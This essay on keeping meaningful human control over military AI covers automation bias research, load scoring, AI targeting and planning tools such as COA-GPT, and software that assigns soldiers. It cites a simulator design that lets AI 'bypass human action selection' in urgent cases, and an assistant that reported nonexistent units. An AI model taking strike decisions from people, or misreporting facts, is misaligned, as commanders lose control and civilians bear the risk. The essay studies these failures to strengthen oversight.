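People rely on the machine when they are short of time. This is automation bias, which Article 36 had in mind when it said that pressing a button is not enough. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that people were most likely to stop checking a machine when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and neither simple practice nor instructions prevented it.

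In a simulated flight task by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), people with a computer aid made two kinds of error. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. For a section leader, the first kind of error would be missing a threat that the software never flagged, and the second would be approving a strike on the wrong vehicle.

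In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to the leader's. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which of the two an unmarked picture showed and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer, and participants could change their decision. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were students and online volunteers with no other information to check, so trained soldiers with a live picture would probably do better. But a leader with 30 requests an hour and a blurred image would also have little else to check.

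Knowing something about AI doesn't reliably stop people from relying on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A ten-hour introduction to drones could give a recruit just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

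In the best-known military case, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq in March 2003, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. A person approved the engagement, so the weapon was under human control if the only test is whether someone was in the loop.

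Adding a software recommendation to each request may cut the leader's time per request from three minutes to one, which would reduce the 90 minutes for 30 requests to half an hour. But because of automation bias, part of that saving would come from checking less. The December draft calls for states to prevent automation bias "as much as possible" but doesn't specify how. Showing the recommendation only after the leader has made a first judgement might help, though people in Holbrook's experiment judged first and still deferred to the machine.

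### A low load score can mean that nobody is judging

A manageable cognitive load is usually treated as necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient. An overloaded leader can't judge well, so a load score above the overload threshold can rule control out. If the planner records that the leader's load stayed below the threshold all night, this shows that the leader was present and not overwhelmed, but not that the leader understood the situation.

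The objection is stronger than this reply allows, because a leader who stops judging requests carefully has a lower load. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence source who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender proposed in Gaza. The Israeli army said its analysts have to examine targets independently. At 20 seconds each, 30 requests an hour take ten minutes. A leader who worked like that would be idle most of the time and would probably have an excellent load score, while a colleague who struggled to judge 20 requests properly would trigger the alarm. A planner that used load alone might then move requests from the careful leader to the careless one.

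Judgement requires enough spare attention, but not a good load score, because the score is a poor measure of attention. Given the false alarms described earlier, an army that withdrew a leader's authority whenever the score went over the threshold would often take it from someone who was coping.

A more defensible rule is to use measurements of human state only as evidence that control is lacking, never as evidence that it is present. If the sleep forecast is very low, or the leader has more requests than there is time to consider, the planner should warn that control is doubtful. If neither is true, two common causes of failure are absent, but control may still be lacking. Nobody should be able to use a graph of low cognitive load after a wrongful strike to prove that the leader exercised judgement.

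Evidence of understanding has to come from exercises that mix right and wrong requests, like the earlier test of a supervisor's monitoring skill. These exercises need many wrong requests, because a leader who catches ten out of ten could still have a true catch rate as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate of at least 90%, the leader would have to catch 29 out of 29. A commander could spread those 29 requests over several exercises, though skills fade and software changes in the meantime.

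### STAR-SKY

Some researchers want to protect the person's judgement by relieving them of other work. To test this, Paul and colleagues, from the defence company Thales, a French air force research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, built a flight simulator called STAR-SKY. Its software can move control of an aircraft between a pilot and an AI system, and it is meant to help designers preserve meaningful human control.

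The pilot flies a Rafale fighter against several ground targets, refuels in the air, avoids missiles and no-fly zones, and uses information from a drone. Paul and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the pilot had no help. In the second, the pilot could switch on a simple autopilot. In the third, an AI system recommended when it should take control of altitude and heading, and the pilot could accept or reject each recommendation.

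| Measure | No help | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3 | 4.4 |

The direction of the results is encouraging, especially since the pilots reported being more alert as their workload fell, when people relieved of work can easily become bored. But Paul and colleagues don't give the number of participants, and all the averages are consistent with just four pilots flying each condition twice. With three targets per flight, those pilots would have missed 8 of 24 strikes with no help, 3 with a simple autopilot and 2 with the AI system, so the AI system's advantage over the autopilot would be one strike. The flights are also listed in the same order each time, with no help first and AI recommendations last. If the pilots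 flew them in that order, practice on a nearly identical mission explains some of the improvement.

The AI system took over the flying, while the pilots still decided whether to strike. This is probably the right division of work, because pilots who don't have to hold an altitude have more time to judge targets. The results don't show whether the pilots used the time that way. They also don't include how often pilots accepted a bad recommendation, which is the most important thing to measure in a test of control.

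Paul and colleagues recommend leaving goals, values and the interpretation of the situation to people. But they also write that in urgent situations the system "may allow AI to bypass human action selection" and take direct control. Few pilots would object to a system that pulls the aircraft up before a crash. If an army extended the same rule to weapons, however, people would lose the decision when requests came fastest. The army would then be responding to a shortage of human time by reducing human control, when it could instead make fewer requests.

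### Approving each strike or setting limits beforehand

A person can exercise judgement in the time available either by approving each strike or by deciding in advance where, when and against what the machine may act alone. The December draft relies on limits set in advance. It would restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and would stop the system from changing its mission significantly without human involvement.

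Approving each strike lets the leader use facts that nobody could know beforehand, such as a crew climbing out of its vehicle with raised hands or a school bus pulling up next to the target. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Requiring approval also gives investigators a specific person and moment to ask about. This control fails when there are too many requests, when the leader trusts the software too much, or when jamming cuts the link. If the link is cut, a machine that needs approval doesn't fire, which is safe for civilians but may not be for the section.

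Leaders have more time to think if they set a weapon's limits beforehand. Suppose a defensive gun detects an attacking drone 900 metres away, approaching at 30 metres a second. The drone will arrive in 30 seconds, which is too soon for a judgement that takes three minutes. But the leader can check in the afternoon that no friendly drones will be in the area, then decide that the gun may fire at small aircraft within one kilometre until midnight. That judgement may well be better than one made under attack. It also fits the tracking condition, provided that the gun can tell a drone from everything else that flies.

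This kind of control is stronger when the limits are narrower. Suppose the leader permits attacks on armoured vehicles along the 4 km road, and that about once every ten hours a harmless vehicle passes that the software would mistake for one. If the permission lasts half an hour, the chance that at least one such vehicle passes is about 5%. It rises to 18% over two hours and 70% over twelve. A cap of one engagement doesn't change those chances, but it prevents a second mistake before a person looks. If the window is long enough and the area wide enough, the leader has approved events that they can't foresee, and the limits no longer give them meaningful control.

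The experts' group had to distinguish choosing a target from setting a limit. In den Bosch recorded the understanding that a "specific group of targets" means one picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which objects to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. Under this understanding, a leader who examines a column of ten trucks for 15 minutes and approves an attack on that column has made one judgement instead of ten, and has saved half the time without handing the choice to a machine. This is legitimate only if the trucks belong together, so the planner shouldn't group requests just to shorten the queue.

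Approving each strike or each identified group is the better choice for the road in the example, because civilians also drive there. The drones should send fewer requests if the leader can't keep up. Limits set beforehand are the only control that can work for the defensive gun. Many missions could use both, with narrow limits set beforehand and a person's approval within them whenever there is time.

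Even with limits set in advance, the team needs an alert person to notice changes, such as refugees starting to use the road, and stop the system. Under the December draft, people should be able to deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. A state could read this as allowing a timer to replace a supervisor, but a timer can only end the mission at the planned hour and can't respond if refugees appear before then.

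The planner can at least choose when the leader has to decide. A leader who sets the limits at 18:00 does so while rested. If the limits expire at 04:00, the leader has to renew them when people are least alert, and may just press "extend". It would be better for the limits to expire when the relief arrives, so that a fresh person looks at the road before anyone allows the machines to continue.

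## Does human control survive when software assigns the people?

Human control can survive if a named person always holds the authority to use force and has a realistic chance to refuse what the planner assigns. These conditions are fairly easy to write into software, but much harder to maintain when a tired leader has to keep up with a fast planner at 04:00. There is little evidence from soldiers on whether the proposed safeguards work.

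Planning software that schedules a leader's decisions around their sleep is already managing the person who is meant to control it. The same software could choose who walks down an exposed road and who stops judging strikes, based partly on readings from wrist-worn sensors.

### Relieving a tired leader

At 04:00 after the short night, the section leader's SAFTE score is 55.6%. Suppose a rested officer at company headquarters also has authority to approve strikes. Sending the engagement requests to that officer might well improve the decisions, but the officer has never seen the road. If a strike then kills civilians, the officer can truthfully say that the request came with no background, and the section leader can truthfully say that they never received it.

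| Arrangement | What happens at 04:00 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The planner suggests a handover and the leader decides | Tired people misjudge how tired they are |
| Assignment with a veto | The officer takes over in five minutes unless the leader objects | A leader who doesn't answer may be asleep |
| Automatic assignment | The officer takes over at once | The leader may carry on as if still in charge |

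Software that only advises does not change who is responsible, but it relies on leaders to judge their own condition. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept six hours a night or less for two weeks got steadily worse at the vigilance test, while their own ratings of sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days.

Automatic assignment is the quickest, and people may like it. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 24 people fetched and built Lego kits with a robot and a human assistant. When the robot assigned all the work, planning took 30 seconds and assembly took 520. When participants assigned it, planning took 315 seconds and assembly took 582. Letting participants choose only their own tasks gave results in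 between. Participants were also more willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the work, although one called taking the thinking away from workers "soul-sucking".

A bad assignment in that laboratory wasted about a minute, and nobody risked being held responsible for a death. None of the experiment's conditions included a veto, though some participants suggested one.

A veto is useful only if people disagree with the machine when they should. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment with 236 West Point cadets. The cadets changed their answers after receiving advice in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets were better at judging when to trust the advice. The cadets were also better at the task,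 getting 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. This may explain part of the difference, because people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice.

Rejecting a machine's output can also be a mistake. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

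*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a way to settle such conflicts in advance: before the mission, the operator agrees whether the person or the software has the final word. In missile defence, an operator may be able to overrule the software until a critical moment, after which it acts by itself. Letting the software act by default makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but it is dangerous for a transfer of authority over strikes, because a leader who doesn't respond could be consenting, asleep or out of radio contact.

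The naval watch handover is a better model. The officer taking over says "I relieve you", and the one leaving stays in charge until answering "I stand relieved". A planner could propose the handover and show the incoming officer what had happened on the road in the last hour, but authority would move only when both people had confirmed it. If the leader didn't answer, the planner would alert the next commander up, who could order the change and would answer for it. In the meantime, no machine that needs approval to fire would do so.

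### How many ground carriers is a medic worth?

To compare assignments, a planner needs weights, numbers that state how bad each kind of loss is. Suppose the outpost urgently needs a bag of medical supplies. The medic can take it on foot in 20 minutes, with a 1% chance of being killed or badly wounded. A ground carrier needs 35 minutes and has a 10% chance of being destroyed. The planner picks the option with the lower cost:

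cost = delay weight × minutes + casualty weight × chance of a casualty + carrier weight × chance of losing the carrier

In this invented example, the carrier weight is always 100.

| Casualty weight | Delay weight | Cost of sending the medic | Cost of sending the carrier | Who goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 45 | Medic |
| 5,000 | 1 | 70 | 45 | Carrier |
| 5,000 | 3 | 110 | 115 | Medic |

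With a delay weight of 1, the software sends the medic unless a casualty is weighted as worse than losing 25 carriers. In the last row, someone has tripled the urgency of the delivery without changing the casualty weight, and the software sends the medic again. That person may not have realised that they were also deciding whether to risk the medic's life.

Real scoring rules can be cruder. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested an Army Research Laboratory system that uses a language model to draft courses of action (alternative plans for a mission). They graded the plans in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed. Trading one unit for one enemy unit therefore left the score unchanged, and losing a tank unit lowered it as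 much as losing a scout unit.

Without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods but lost more of its own units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest the extra losses may have occurred because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the other methods could keep adjusting. A human expert, who could also adjust throughout, lost the fewest units and scored slightly higher than the best version of COA-GPT. A commander who saw only the total score would have missed COA-GPT's extra losses. Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army discusses COA-GPT in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) and warns against relying too much on numerical measures.

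Commanders make the same trade whenever they send a medic down a road, even if they never write it down, so refusing to use weights doesn't avoid it. People can at least inspect and argue about written weights. The planner should show the leader both the recommended plan and the point where the decision switches, in this case 25 carriers. That number would be unpleasant to read, but the leader could then reject it.

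Small risks add up, so one more rule is necessary. A planner that treats each delivery separately may send the same medic every time, and 20 trips that each carry a 1% risk of death or serious injury carry an 18% risk together. An army could limit each person's total risk and let the planner exceed that limit only on a commander's order.

### Plans in seconds

In July 2026 the U.S. Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the aim of cutting planning from days or hours to seconds. Leaders can sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want, which is supposed to reduce misunderstandings and cognitive load. The article gives no measurements of misunderstandings, cognitive load, the quality of the plans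 or how carefully officers checked them. It appeared on July 24, five days before the exercise ended, so it could hardly have included final results.

The 2024 experiment didn't test whether a commander would notice a bad plan, because its "human feedback" consisted of the same two prepared instructions for every plan.

In the US Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of them would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that in the next round, DASH-3, 97% of the plans from the best of six companies' tools were viable, compared with 48% of the plans by military staff, who took about 19 minutes. A commander who approved all of that tool's plans without reading them would have had fewer unworkable plans than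 one who relied on the staff.

The comparison put the staff at a disadvantage because they had to solve unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress. The winning company had also reformatted the whole briefing package so its software could read it. A viable plan may still expose the medic or a village to more risk than a commander would accept.

When AI produces plans quickly, a commander in a hurry will be tempted to cut the check. DASH-3's AI planned up to 90% faster, which would mean about two minutes instead of 19. If a proper check takes eight minutes, it then makes up four-fifths of the total time. The check will also usually seem unnecessary. If 97% of plans are sound, an officer who examines 20 has a 54% chance of finding nothing wrong.

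Fewer people may also be left to do the checking. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Pentagon's AI targeting software, the Maven Smart System, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

Advice can also distract people from the situation it is about. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, asked ten civilians to protect a simulated site by sending out a drone, guards and a patrol boat. With 14 threats in ten minutes, the participants investigated 84% of the threats without the assistant and 67% with a language model's suggestions on the screen. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and put only about one detailed question to it per session. Today's models would give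 better suggestions, but people would still have to read them while new threats appeared.

The time a fast planner saves is best spent testing the plan. At the Army's staff college, 32 students used AI to play nine turns of a wargame in a day instead of the usual two, according to DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*. They reviewed the output of each turn and sent back corrections. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade used AI in an April exercise to issue a first warning order in under half an hour, and spent more time on wargaming. The battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead, which left time to rehearse. This approach works for a defence planned days in advance, but it won't help a leader who has two minutes to answer a request.

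### Wearing the sensor under orders

If the section's planner gets its fatigue estimates from wrist trackers, the data it uses to take two drones away from an exhausted supervisor could also reach a promotion board. A sergeant could also use it to see which soldiers were awake at 02:00 when they should have been asleep. Either use gives soldiers a reason to hide their condition.

Soldiers already hide problems when their names are attached. In a US infantry brigade back from Iraq, soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in an anonymous survey as in the Army's routine screening (Warner et al., 2011). A sleep tracker is harder to falsify than a questionnaire, but a soldier can still have a sleeping friend wear it. The planning software would then give the most work to the soldiers who were best at hiding their tiredness.

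Consent offers little protection, because a soldier who refuses a lawful order can face punishment. American medical privacy rules let health-care providers give commanders information about a service member when the mission requires it. A stricter Pentagon instruction normally bars providers from telling commanders about mental health care without a specific reason, such as a risk of harm to the service member, to others or to the mission. These rules were written for clinics and generally don't cover a tracker that a unit hands out itself.

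The Pentagon's rules for research protect soldiers better. Superiors may not pressure subordinates to take part in a study, and the chain of command has to stay away from recruitment sessions. A soldier could therefore refuse to wear a tracker during an experiment, then have to wear it once the army adopts it.

European data protection law gives health data special protection and treats consent as doubtful when the organisation collecting the data has far more power than the person giving consent, as a public authority often does. But the law does not cover national security, and how far it binds armed forces depends on the country.

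The same doubt about consent appears in the ethical literature. In *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013), Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney discuss whether people who have to follow orders can freely agree to drugs and devices that change their abilities. Military doctors also face a conflict called dual loyalty, because they owe care to the patient and must provide the commander with soldiers who are fit for duty. A doctor at least has a professional duty to the patient, which a planner lacks.

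If soldiers can't consent freely, limits on how the army uses their readings have to provide most of the protection. The army could keep the readings away from promotion boards and disciplinary hearings, and delete them after a fixed time. The planner could also show the leader only the result, such as "can supervise two drones", and not the heart rate or sleep record behind it. Soldiers would have to trust the army to keep to these limits, and one leaked sleep record could destroy that trust.

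Even a right to refuse the sleep tracker needs careful design. If the planner treats missing data as a full night's sleep, a soldier who refuses gets the worst shifts. If it treats missing data as exhaustion, soldiers can refuse in order to avoid work. Estimating sleep from the duty roster is less accurate than tracking it, but fairer than either of these defaults.

### When the reading was wrong

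A tracker might record four hours of sleep for a section leader who was lying awake under shelling. If the planning software then keeps assigning engagement requests to the leader at 04:00, and the leader approves a strike on a truck full of farmers, four parties could be responsible.

The leader made the final judgement and is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system. But an honest mistake about the truck would probably not be a war crime, because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. National military law can still punish carelessness, for example if the leader knew they were too tired to judge and didn't ask for relief.

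Commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew, or should have known, about them and failed to act. This rule requires a crime by somebody else, so it may not apply if the leader made an honest mistake. A commander who kept using trackers after reports that they recorded lying still as sleep could face discipline for that decision instead.

The developer is harder to hold liable. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned about the dangers it knew of. A company that knew about the sleep error and didn't disclose it could lose this protection.

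The state is the party most clearly responsible, whichever officer or program made the error. The Hague Convention of 1907 made states responsible for all acts by members of their armed forces, and liable for compensation when those forces break the laws of war. But the farmers' families may have no court that will hear their claim. US law, for example, bars most claims for harm that arises from combat or occurs abroad. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations even when nobody committed a crime.

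When errors in assigning people cause harm, it seems right for the state to pay for it, since it chose to let software assign its soldiers, and for individuals to answer for what they knew or ignored. Otherwise an army could benefit from the software's speed while leaving a lieutenant to bear the risk.

### What has been tried

Showing people the reasons for a recommendation is the proposed safeguard with the best evidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Seeing how the recommender reached its advice made them better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but seeing its confidence didn't help. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, most studies find such a benefit, but some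 find none, and in at least one, people became more inclined to agree with the machine.

The software's reasons for an assignment have to be short. In convoy simulations that Barnes and colleagues describe, brief text explanations reduced misuse of the software's route suggestions, but unnecessary information hurt performance. Unlike explanations for choosing a vehicle, explanations for assigning people can also reveal private health information. "You are taking two drones because your colleague is exhausted" is clear and useful, but it discloses the colleague's condition to the whole section. "Your colleague has reached the limit" would usually be enough.

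A planner could also show how thoroughly its makers have tested it. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. But both kinds of adviser gave right and wrong advice, so the cadets were responding to a label. Such a label is a safeguard only if someone independent verifies it.

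Reminders of the law may help a little. Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports that telling troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. But the survey measured only what troops said they would do, and people would soon click away a reminder shown with every request.

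Logs are necessary for deciding who is responsible. A useful log would store the readings, the weights, the options the planner rejected, and who approved or overruled the result. Price and colleagues' chat logs showed that their assistant had once confirmed extra armed units that didn't exist. Finding such an error afterwards is useful, but it doesn't protect anyone during the mission. Logs also hold personal data that soldiers have reason to worry about, so investigators should be able to open them only for a specific incident.

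Some units have reserved certain jobs for people. The 101st Airborne brigade kept AI out of developing courses of action because its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, thought language models were bad at three-dimensional space. A Modern War Institute article describes a brigade that made a similar choice but had AI ask hard questions about the staff's own plan. This is a good role for software because the staff still has to find the answers. Bell's brigade held its defence, but there was no comparison unit, so nobody can say how much the division of work contributed. AI also processed all of the more than 25,000 reports that reached the brigade's intelligence section in ten days, so although the officers wrote the plan themselves, they relied on information that software had already sorted.

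The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, says that a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. The people in the team also need a rule for lost communications. If the link fails halfway through a handover, the drone supervisor may think that a colleague has taken two drones while the colleague is still waiting for them, leaving half the road unwatched.

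The simplest fallback is for everyone to keep their last confirmed assignment, then switch at a set time to a roster the leader approved before the mission. The roster will be worse than the planner's latest assignment because it doesn't reflect who has tired since the leader approved it. But each soldier can carry it on paper, and it lists who may approve a strike.
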